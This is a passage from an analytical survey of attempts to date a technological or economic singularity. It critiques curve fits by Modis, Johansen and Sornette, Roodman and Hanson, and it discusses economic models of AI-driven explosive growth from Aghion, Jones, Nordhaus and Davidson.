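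Korotayev's own interpretation also has a problem, because a hyperbola has no inflection point and so his fit can't show where one lies. The evidence for a slowdown comes from the comparison with population. If the slowdown began decades before 2029, then 2029 is only a date by which the acceleration had to end, not the date of the inflection point.

Modis came to a similar view with a different curve. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a critique of Kurzweil's book, he accused believers in the singularity of neglecting natural laws, precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty. For Modis, the relevant law is logistic growth. Kurzweil had argued that new technologies take over as old ones level off. Modis replied in 2012 that a chain of S-curves itself forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

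Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to that time. He separately fitted an exponential and the bell-shaped curve of a logistic's growth rate to the change per milestone.

| Forecast | Next milestone | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
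|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Logistic | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 | 2270 | 2515 |

The exponential here is a function of the number of milestones. The calendar time between milestones shrinks by a constant factor, so this forecast also goes to infinity soon after 2022. Modis thought the uncertainty in that date could easily exceed 20 years. In the logistic version, change peaks in the mid-1990s.

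Modis admitted that the logistic fitted only a little better and that this was a weak argument. He relied more on the absence of any obvious new milestone by 2012, three years after the exponential forecast date. That counts against the exponential, but it doesn't show that the logistic is right. If future historians count the large language models of the early 2020s as a milestone, they will have arrived about halfway between his two forecast dates.

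The sign of a slowdown in his data is also slight. The last complete gap is 45 years, almost as long as the 50-year gap before it, while most earlier gaps were much shorter than their predecessors. The same gap moves Korotayev's end date past 2000. Modis's forecasts of other ceilings are also a reason for caution. He expected internet use to level off at 72 percent of the population in the United States and about 67 percent in the European Union, and to reach a temporary ceiling of 33 percent elsewhere. Internet use has since risen well past all three levels.

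### How uncertain the dates are

Three physicists later fitted both lists again and got quite different dates. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, assume that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. Let M be the number of milestones so far, and suppose that combinations of i milestones succeed in proportion to αⁱ, where α is now a number between 0 and 1. Adding up all possible combinations gives approximately

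dM/dt = νe^(βM), where β = ln(1 + α)

and ν sets the time scale. If ρ is the rate of new milestones, dM/dt, then differentiating gives dρ/dt = βρ². This is the simple hyperbolic rule, and it produces the same kind of curve as Korotayev's.

Their fit gave 2058 ± 18 for Modis's list and 2016 ± 3 for Panov's, a difference of 42 years. Korotayev's dates for the two lists were two years apart, although the data and the type of curve were nearly the same.

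Part of the difference comes from a mistake. Modis counted his "years ago" from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted them from 2020, which puts the sequencing of the human genome in 2015. Counting from 2000 changes 2058 to 2038, which is still 22 years from the other date.

The rest comes largely from the method. Bellina and colleagues make the curve pass exactly through the last observed rate, so the end date is the year of the event where that rate is measured, plus the gap after it divided by β. For Panov's list this is 1950 + 40/0.608, or 2016. Lengthening that gap by one year would move the date by 1.6 years, or by nearly two years for Modis's list. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that the date depends strongly on where the data end and call a reliable estimate "almost impossible".

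They also argue that the singularity disappears once time moves in steps, as it does for real events. This is true of a model that advances by a fixed interval, such as a year, because its rate is finite after every step. Their own forecast, however, moves from one milestone to the next, with new ones in 2045 and 2065, the second after the supposed singularity. But the gaps of 45, 30 and 20 years keep shrinking by about a third, so they add up to a finite total, as the gaps of 100, 50 and 25 years did. Continuing the procedure gives infinitely many milestones by about 2103.

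A narrow error range doesn't make such a date trustworthy, because the range assumes that the fitted curve still applies. Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population from 1000 to 2020 and got a blow-up in 2084, with an error of only 0.6 years. Their date is 58 years later than von Foerster's. Their curve has population growing by about 120 million people a year, but actual growth between 2020 and 2023 averaged about 75 million.

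Bellina and colleagues also mention an earlier estimate by Korotayev, which put a singularity in world economic output per person in 2005. The date was close to the 2008 financial crisis, but they consider this a coincidence. The curve had predicted unlimited growth rather than a crisis.

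## Blow-up dates fitted to world economic output

Economists have estimated world economic output back to prehistory, which gives forecasters a record of growth that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. In 2001 Johansen and Sornette dated a singularity in population, output and share prices to 2052, plus or minus ten years. In 2020 the economist David Roodman fitted a different kind of model to output and got a median date of 2047. The two dates are close, but output contributed very little to the 2001 estimate.

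### One date for population, output and shares

Johansen and Sornette used United Nations figures for population since the year 0, estimates of world output over the same period by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and six share indices. The longest index was a version of the Dow Jones that runs back to 1790. To these series they applied a power law,

p = A + B(t* − t)^z,

where t* is the blow-up date and A, B and z are constants. A negative z sends p to infinity at t*, and z = −1 with A = 0 gives the simple hyperbola.

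For world output, they plotted the series with t* fixed at 2040, 2050 and 2060 instead of fitting the date, and found that the power law described it quite satisfactorily each time. The output data are therefore compatible with 2052, but also with 2040 and 2060.

For output and shares they also took logarithms before applying the power law, partly to reduce the effect of inflation, but a logarithm doesn't remove inflation. They tried subtracting an average of 4 percent a year and got the same pattern. This was bound to happen, because a constant inflation rate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and subtracting a straight line doesn't remove a bend. American prices rose much more in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, so inflation may explain some of the upward bend in the share indices.

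### Swings that get shorter

The simple fit to population gave 2078, and Johansen and Sornette considered such dates unreliable because the data wander so far from the curve. They suspected that the wandering had a pattern, and added a wave:

p = A + B(t* − t)^z + C(t* − t)^z cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ).

The wave is called "log-periodic" because it repeats at equal intervals of ln(t* − t) rather than of time. Each swing is shorter than the last by a factor of e^(2π/ω). For population, the fitted ω was about 6.3, which makes the factor about 2.7. If one crest falls 270 years before the blow-up, the next two fall 100 and 37 years before it.

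The wave appears in the mathematics when the exponent becomes a complex number. Johansen and Sornette pointed to physical systems that behave this way, such as materials about to break, and to their own earlier work on share prices before crashes. They also wanted a more precise date. If the swings are part of the process, a formula that includes them leaves less unexplained error and narrows the range of likely dates. The typical error fell to about a quarter of its previous size.

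That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula has seven adjustable constants and the versions of the population series had only 15 to 19 points. Johansen and Sornette argued that three of the constants shouldn't count because they can be found from the others by solving linear equations, but those equations still use the data. They also noted that population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression, so the compilers' methods could have produced some of the swings.

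The date was tested by repeating the fit with different parts of the population series. Dropping the earliest centuries changed it little, but dropping the latest years changed it a lot.

| Last population figure used | Fitted blow-up date | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Apart from the 1970 fit, which they considered discrepant, all the fits give dates between 2043 and 2062. The figure "2052 ± 10" comes from that range, so the ± 10 is the spread of several overlapping fits, not a statistical margin of error. Adding thirty years of data moved the date 28 years later, so the blow-up stayed about sixty years after the end of the series.

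The Dow Jones provided the second piece of evidence for the claim. They fitted a still more flexible formula to it and kept only solutions whose constants lay in a range chosen partly from their work on earlier crashes. Five solutions remained, with dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. They preferred 2053, which had the smallest error, but the 2046 solution's error was less than a hundredth of a percent larger.

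The 2053 solution also predicted that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and in 2026 it was still far short of 100,000.

### Eighty years early

Johansen and Sornette expected the change of regime around their date to be abrupt and irreversible. Their guesses about what would follow ranged from ecological decline to a society that values knowledge over material goods. They also considered the colonisation of other planets, which might start another acceleration and lead to another singularity centuries later.

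They knew that population growth had already peaked, at 2.1 percent a year in 1970, about 80 years before their blow-up date. They answered that real systems always smooth out a mathematical singularity. For example, a coin spinning on a table rattles faster and faster, and in theory would complete infinitely many turns in a finite time, but friction stops it just before. Eighty years is only 4 percent of the two thousand years in their data, so they concluded that humanity had probably entered the transition already.

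However, nearly all of the predicted growth falls within four percent of the period. With a blow-up in 2052 and an exponent of −1.4, close to their estimates, population would have multiplied by 19 between 1970 and 2042. The curve stopped matching the actual population before any of that growth happened. Their answer also makes the claim hard to refute, because both continued acceleration and a slowdown eight decades before the blow-up date would count as support.

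Their explanation for why population and the economy should share a date is more persuasive. Suppose technology A grows at the rate A^θK^β, where K is the stock of capital. If capital is fixed, technology blows up only when θ is above 1, but if capital grows with output, it is enough for θ + β to be above 1. For example, θ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 would produce a blow-up, though neither factor could cause one alone. When one quantity goes to infinity, the others do too, at the same moment.

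### Adding chance to the curve

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) started from the same kind of feedback but treated history as partly random. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and explained the project for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Most economists would forecast this century's growth from present conditions. Because population growth is slowing and American output per head has grown by a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820, they would expect world growth to settle at 2.5 percent or less. Roodman wanted to compare this "inside view" with an "outside view" based only on the long historical record.

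Earlier studies drew a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error with no effect on later growth. But a plague or an early invention changes the size of a real economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards, so small differences can have huge effects. Roodman simulated an economy with four inputs, three of which started at 0.03117, and it exploded around 1800. When he started those three at 0.03107, it sank into permanent poverty.

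A random process handles this by giving a probability for every path instead of a single path. Roodman's equation for output Y is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σY^(1+B/2)dW.

The term with s is the output that people reinvest in technology, capital and population. Dividing it by Y gives its contribution to the growth rate, sY^B, so growth speeds up as output rises if B is above zero. The constant δ covers steady decay, such as forgotten knowledge. In the last term, dW is a random shock at each instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Each shock changes Y, so it also changes all later growth.

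Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47 percent. With his other constants, this implies growth of about 0.16 percent a year in the year 1, 0.56 percent in 1820 and 7.1 percent in 2019.

### The output series

Roodman's preferred series has 36 figures for world output, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per head, mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For 10,000 BCE he assumed a subsistence income of $400. Maddison gives income figures for only a few early dates, and Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population between them.

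That assumption can be wrong. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land. In Roodman's series, however, world income per head falls between 1300 and 1400. To allow for poor data, Roodman gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

### How the equation gives 2047

The substitution X = Y^(−B) makes the date easier to follow, because X reaches zero when output Y goes to infinity. Apart from the shocks, X falls in nearly a straight line, as 1/x does in the test for a simple hyperbola. X also follows an equation already used in finance to model interest rates, so Roodman could calculate exact probabilities for it.

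Under his estimates, X falls each year by about 3.5 percent of its 2019 value, which would bring it to zero in just under 29 years. Shocks move that date earlier in some simulated histories and later in others, and the median date is 2047.

Even if every constant were exactly right, the shocks would spread the blow-up dates around that year, with 90 percent of them between about 2039 and 2059. The constants are also uncertain, which gives the median itself a standard error of 8 years. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from the choice of data.

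| Data | Median blow-up date |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 2047 |
| The same, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| The same, ending in 2000, with DeLong's output figures | 2022 |
| World output since 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 2073 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |
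| World output per head since 10,000 BCE | 2028 |
| French output per head since 10,000 BCE | 2065 |

Roodman "mildly" preferred the series that gives 2047. He left out the million-year record because language may have changed how growth works, and he used one figure per decade because yearly figures include business-cycle swings. He warned that the equation suits total output better than population or output per head.

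Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the blow-up date. When Roodman shrank the whole series in proportion to its uncertainty, cutting the figure for 10,000 BCE by almost two-thirds, the date moved only from 2047 to 2050. Enlarging the series in the same way gave 2043. The last two decades of data had a much bigger effect, moving the date from 2031 to 2047.

### A date from two points

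A calculation with two points per line shows why. If the growth rate is proportional to the square root of output, Y, then 1/√Y falls in a straight line over time and reaches zero at the blow-up date. In trillions of dollars, Roodman's series has output at 0.741 in 1820, 13.75 in 1970 and 73.6 in 2019, so 1/√Y is 1.162, 0.270 and 0.117. The line through 1820 and 1970 reaches zero in 2015, and the line through 1820 and 2019 reaches it in 2041.

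The table repeats this for output per head, which rose from $712 to $3,725 and then $9,663. The last column is based on the assumption that the growth rate rises in direct proportion to the quantity, as in the simple hyperbola, so the plot uses 1/Y.

| Points used | Growth rate rises with the square root | Growth rate rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, 1820 and 1970 | 2015 | 1979 |
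| Total output, 1820 and 2019 | 2041 | 2021 |
| Output per head, 1820 and 1970 | 2087 | 2005 |
| Output per head, 1820 and 2019 | 2093 | 2035 |

Under the square-root rule, ending the data in 1970 makes the date for total output 26 years earlier. Using output per head instead of total output makes the date 52 years later, because output per head has grown much less and its line has further to fall. A steeper rule makes the date earlier again. In Roodman's fit for output per head, the growth rate rose with a power of 1.7, which is how the fit could give 2028, earlier than his date for total output.

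### Slow growth since 1960

World output has kept growing, but its growth has not accelerated. The next table compares the growth rate from Roodman's fitted equation at the start of each period with growth in his data.

| Period | Equation (% a year) | Actual (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
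| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Roodman calculated where each figure in the series fell in the range the model predicted for it. From 1960 onwards, each figure fell lower in its range than the one before. By a rough calculation, output in 2019 was in the bottom quarter of the range predicted from 2010. When he refitted the model for each figure, using only earlier data, output was unexpectedly high in the century after 1820 and unexpectedly low in the decades since 1960.

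A place in the bottom quarter isn't very surprising under the model because the model assumes very large shocks. With the fitted constants, the random part of growth in 2019 has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year. Actual yearly growth stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent from 1950 to 2019. Roodman tied the size of the shocks to the growth term to keep the mathematics solvable, and he acknowledged that this may misstate how random history is. His model also failed a test of whether successive surprises are independent. The surprises come in runs, which suggests that the model is missing something other than luck.

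Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that no explosion ever happens. This number, his most extreme, would be meaningful only if the equation were certainly right, and his own tests show that it isn't.

Roodman posted the paper again in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019, and nobody seems to have refitted the model since. World output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year since 2019, less than half the 7 percent that the equation gives. If we keep his constants but restart from the output that this growth would have produced by 2025, the median date is 2050. Each year of 3 percent growth therefore delays the date by about half a year, and refitting the constants would probably delay it further.

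### What an infinite forecast could mean

Roodman calls the forecast of infinite output implausible, but he still thinks the model is informative. He argues on theoretical grounds that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. If all the inputs to production, including technology and population, depend on output, the growth rate is almost never steady. Standard models produce steady growth only because their designers let some input grow at a constant rate, independently of output. American population would be a natural candidate for that input, but its growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while output per head kept growing much as before.

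He lists three things the equation leaves out that would matter near a blow-up. Real investment takes time, whereas the equation reinvests output instantly. People would change how much they save and consume as growth took off. Production also uses up natural resources. When he added such a resource to his simulated economy, the explosion began about a thousand years sooner, then the resource ran out and output collapsed to zero.

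Roodman reads the infinity as a warning of instability in either direction. Output might become very large, and he considers AI the most plausible cause, or the economy might destroy something it depends on. His conclusion is close to Johansen and Sornette's, except that he doesn't claim a new regime is due around a particular year.

### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

Both studies assume that the same process has driven growth throughout. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI and long-run history, questioned whether anyone can know that in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020). He examined the hypothesis that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output for most of history before the twentieth century. He argued that the early figures are too close to guesswork to support this hypothesis, and that growth may have changed in a few separate jumps, mainly with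 the arrival of farming and industry.

The earliest estimates rest on little evidence. In Roodman's series, world population rises from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, so a 25 percent error in one figure could account for all the growth in those five thousand years. Estimates for later periods disagree even about whether income per head rose or fell. Between the years 1 and 1000, it falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's figures but rises from $404 to $494 under DeLong's method.

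Much of the dispute is about the centuries before the industrial revolution. In Roodman's data, output grew by 0.04 percent a year from 1 to 1000, 0.17 percent from 1000 to 1500, 0.31 percent from 1500 to 1820 and 1.4 percent from 1820 to 1913. Taken at face value, these figures show growth speeding up long before factories. If the middle figures are wrong, growth could instead have been slow until about 1800 and then jumped. Garfinkel also gathered archaeological evidence from radiocarbon dates that farming set off distinct accelerations in different regions at different times.

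The forecast depends on whether growth accelerated smoothly or in separate jumps. A smooth acceleration that continues has a blow-up date, but after a jump ends, growth stays at its new rate and the curve can't be used to date the next jump. AI Impacts points out in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* that the economist Robin Hanson's view of history as a series of separate "growth modes" implies slower growth for now but possibly a much faster mode later.

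Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that the question is whether B is above zero, not whether it equals 1. Rejecting strict proportionality (B = 1) doesn't rule out his own estimate of 0.55, and any positive B leads to a singularity. He also objected that nobody can say which account fits better without specifying how the errors behave. But he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

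Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve as the simpler model. A model with several eras has more constants to choose, so any particular version starts out less likely and needs a better fit to compensate. This argument seems right, but with data this poor the conclusion depends heavily on how much one values simplicity. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, took a middle position in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calling the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

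Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, calculated in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that Roodman's model gives a 50 percent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. Davidson preferred models in which new ideas become harder to find, so that steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. Such models allow for the long acceleration and make it unsurprising that growth per head in the leading economies has not increased since 1880.

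The same models accelerate if more output leads to more people, as it did before birth rates fell. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this change in birth rates to explain both trends. On this account, the long record shows what happens when more output increases every input, including the number of people who have ideas. The record gives little evidence about when that condition might return, so a date derived from the old trend using Roodman's equation doesn't apply under current conditions.

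## Growth modes and tests for an economic singularity

Economists have also used tests for a singularity that don't involve infinity. Some look for a much shorter doubling time for world output, and others for growth above a minimum rate or a rising share of income going to the owners of machines. Their dates range from the late twentieth century to well after 2100.

### Hunting, farming and industry

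Robin Hanson's "growth modes" are long periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this idea to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BCE, mostly DeLong's. He revised the paper several times, and the May 2000 version gives these figures:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
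|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | 9.2 so far |

Industry's 6.3 years looks wrong at first, because world output was doubling about every 15 years in 2000. The explanation lies in how Hanson combines an old economy x with a new economy y:

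C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, the two modes add up. A large a makes the switch sudden, and a value near zero makes it slow. Hanson's fit gives 2.4 for the change to farming, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the change to industry, since farming and industry helped each other. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the old and new rates. For industry, the weight on the new rate reaches one half only in 2020, so on this account the industrial revolution is about half complete.

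The formula implies that world output should have grown by about 5 percent in 2000 and almost 6 percent in 2026, and nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2025. Output actually grew about 2.4-fold, based on Roodman's figures and growth of 3 percent a year since 2019. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, the last of which doubles every 15 years. That version implies a threefold rise, which is still too high.

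Hanson ran a similar check using only the data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The combined version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the halfway point of industrialisation in 2060. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than dates.

He also compared his modes with a hyperbola. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, against 1.7 percent for the modes. However, his model should fit better because it has eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three.

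In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", and he applies the term to growth of the whole economy. The arrival of farming and the industrial revolution were both singularities by this definition. Growth after each one was exponential again but much faster, so output was finite at every date.

### When the next mode might arrive

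Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. To estimate how fast the economy would then grow, he divides the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by each of the three earlier speed-ups, which gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow about seven-million-fold in a year, and Hanson expected it to run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

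To estimate when the next mode will begin, Hanson counts how many times output doubled in each mode. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1996 or 1976. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the date is 2072. Hanson also counts only the doublings after a mode becomes dominant, which for industry means after 2020. The three earlier modes then give dates of 2067, 2075 and 2120.

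The *IEEE Spectrum* article uses rounder numbers that don't quite agree. It gives speed-ups of 60 and 250 times and a current doubling time of 15 years, and concludes that the economy would soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. The printed range fits the older doubling time of 6.3 years. The article also says that industry has doubled output ten times and would reach 16 doublings by about 2075, but six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098.

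These forecasts rest on very few observations. The output record contains only two transitions, and the third speed-up comes from comparing the growth of the human population with the growth of animal brains, which Hanson accepts is not a measure of output. Even if speed-ups are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the next one would have only a 50 percent chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the three. With two observations, the chance is one in three. Both figures assume that another mode is possible.

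Hanson's fit for the hunting era relies on a few population estimates: about 10,000 people 2 million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BCE and 4 million when farming began. A mailing-list post, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, quotes an earlier version of the fit in which hunting doubled every 130,000 years, only about ten times faster than the mode before it. Applying that speed-up to industry gives a next doubling time of seven months instead of two weeks. The three speed-ups nearly agreed only after Hanson had changed the prehistoric figures and added data on animal brains.

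Hanson's confidence has varied. He wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) that a faster mode might begin within 50 years, with a doubling time of one month to four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper (Hanson, 2000), he says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

The idea of modes can also be tested against the past. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson writes that growth should have sped up smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. Many people see a separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, which would add a transition to his list. He admits the data are pretty poor.

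The number of transitions also depends on which curve counts as normal growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. Those amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which makes three breaks where Hanson sees one long industrial transition.

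Hanson's argument about causes doesn't depend on the fit. Improving one small sector can't speed up a whole economy much, but a cheap replacement for human labour could, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He expected the replacement to be computer copies of human brains. They would only need to be quicker to produce than people, not cleverer, as in Scott Alexander's argument about AI.

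### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out what AI would have to do to produce more extreme growth. In what they call a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, list a permanent one-time rise in the growth rate as a separate possibility, and Hanson's modes are of this kind.

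Machines that can do every task involved in making goods are enough for a Type I explosion. Output is then Y = AK, where K is capital and A is the level of technology, because the economy no longer needs workers. If people invest a share s of output and A grows at the rate g, output grows at the rate

g + sA,

ignoring wear and tear. Since A grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, apart from the constant g. For example, if sA starts at 6 percent and g is 2 percent, output grows by 8 percent a year at first, 14 percent after 35 years and 26 percent after 70.

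A Type II explosion can follow if machines also do all the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones write the growth of technology as

dA/dt = KA^φ,

where φ measures how far existing knowledge helps people or machines to find more. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more capital, and more capital does more research. With this loop in place, any φ above zero leads to infinite output at a finite date.

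Automation doesn't have to be complete if machines can partly make up for scarce workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when a plentiful input can easily replace a scarce one. For an elasticity of exactly 1, let α be the automated share of tasks in production and β the automated share in research, and let output be proportional to A^σ. A Type II explosion then occurs if

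σβ/((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1.

The table gives the smallest automated share that satisfies this condition when σ is 1 and the share is the same in production and research.

| Effect of past discoveries on research (φ) | Automated share needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (they help a lot) | More than 33% |
| 0 | More than 50% |
| −1 (they make it harder) | More than 67% |
| −3 (they make it much harder) | More than 80% |

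In this model, enough automation can overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Charles Jones has since identified an error in one step of the published proof and credited Philip Trammell with a correct proof, so the result still holds.

Aghion and colleagues classify Kurzweil's 2045 singularity as Type I, which fits his denial of literal infinity. They read Vinge as predicting Type II. This reading seems doubtful because Vinge's dates are for the creation of superhuman minds.

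### Bottlenecks

The condition in the last table fails if the elasticity is below 1, because every task is then essential and the slowest one holds back the rest. Suppose that machines have productivity a in a share p of all tasks, and that productivity in the other tasks is b. With an elasticity of one half, output is

Y = 1/(p/a + (1 − p)/b).

If a and b both start at 1, so does Y. As a goes to infinity, output rises only to b/(1 − p), so infinitely good machines in half of all tasks double output, and in 90 percent of tasks they raise it tenfold. After that, output grows only as fast as b.

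This bottleneck rules out a Type II explosion whenever some essential task can't improve without limit. It also rules out a Type I explosion if progress in that task is slow enough. This holds even if machines can do the task. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while Carnot's theorem limits the efficiency of power plants, however intelligent their designers are. Over the same period, faster computers did not make economic growth accelerate.

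The economist William Nordhaus takes a more optimistic view of physical limits in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017). He calculates that the energy needed for one computer operation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s, and argues that other uses of energy and materials could in theory shrink as fast as production grows. However, computing is a favourable example, because no one expects similar energy savings in heating houses or smelting steel.

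With an elasticity above 1, by contrast, capital could replace researchers altogether, and the model explodes under fairly general conditions even without AI. This is one reason Aghion and colleagues concentrate on values below 1. In his 2026 essay *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s without making anyone 100 million times more productive.

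### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus wanted a "running scoreboard" that would show whether the economy was stagnating, growing steadily or accelerating. He counted growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity. At that rate, output doubles in less than four years.

In Nordhaus's model, the economy uses labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital gradually becomes the dominant input, leading to a Type I explosion. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes 80 percent, so Nordhaus uses that share as the threshold to watch.

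The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but this alone isn't a sign of an economic singularity, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus therefore checked whether American consumers were shifting their spending towards goods with falling prices, using 89 categories of spending from 1929 onwards. The categories whose prices fell fastest slightly lost share, which slowed total growth by around 0.1 percent a year. Information technology did gain share as its prices fell, but Nordhaus found no consistent pattern across its six categories. Even a strong shift towards goods with falling prices would only have raised total growth towards that of the fastest sector, without producing a singularity.

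His main tests concern production, and all of them use data from the United States.

| Sign of a coming singularity | Data | Result | Time until 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | Ambiguous, close to 1 | – |
| Rising productivity growth | 1890–2014 | Negative, with a peak in the 1950s and 1.0% a year since 2000 | – |
| Rising capital share of income | 1948–2015 | Positive, up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | 100 years, ± 20 |
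| Capital growing ever faster than output | Since 1960 | Negative, with a slowly falling ratio | – |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | 1960–2012 | Positive, though the share of computers fell recently | More than 100 years |
| Unmeasured gains showing up as productivity in other industries | To 2014 | Negative | – |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. His model, like that of Aghion and colleagues, depends most on the elasticity, the one quantity for which he says the data provide little or no evidence.

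The estimate from the capital share is very rough. Nordhaus extended the trend since 2000, a rise of 0.47 percentage points a year, and found that the share would reach 80 percent around 2100. That is closer to 85 years than the 100 in his summary, and it implies a starting share of about 40 percent. At the average pace since 1990, about 0.2 points a year, reaching 80 percent would take 200 years. He also warns that housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise.

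The capital share may not be a reliable sign. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year until they do nearly everything, yet capital's share of income settles at about one-third. Workers still earn the rest because the few tasks left to them are essential. In another simulation, the capital share stays constant for 150 years while growth keeps speeding up.

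Productivity growth is a more direct sign of an economic singularity, because a singularity must eventually raise it. The figures in Nordhaus (2021) stop in 2014, before the current generation of AI. In a 2026 essay, Jones still describes American growth as stable, at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity grows by steady amounts rather than steady percentages across countries and periods. If a productivity index rises 1 point a year, its growth rate is 1 percent at 100 and only 0.5 percent at 200. If they are right, constant percentage growth in productivity would already be an acceleration, and Nordhaus's test would not detect it.

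In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson noted that the evidence went against four of the six predictions in an early version of Nordhaus's paper. But if Hanson is right about how growth will change, the tests could fail for decades before a sudden acceleration. In his example, a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth is 6 percent higher than before, say 3.18 percent instead of 3. The year before, it is less than 0.4 percent higher. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, the economy is doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. Nordhaus's tests could detect a slow approach to a singularity well in advance, but they would give only a few years' warning of a sudden one.

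### Ten percent or thirty

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30 percent a year, about ten times its recent pace. At 30 percent, output doubles every 2.6 years. Like Nordhaus's 20 percent, this definition gives a threshold date.

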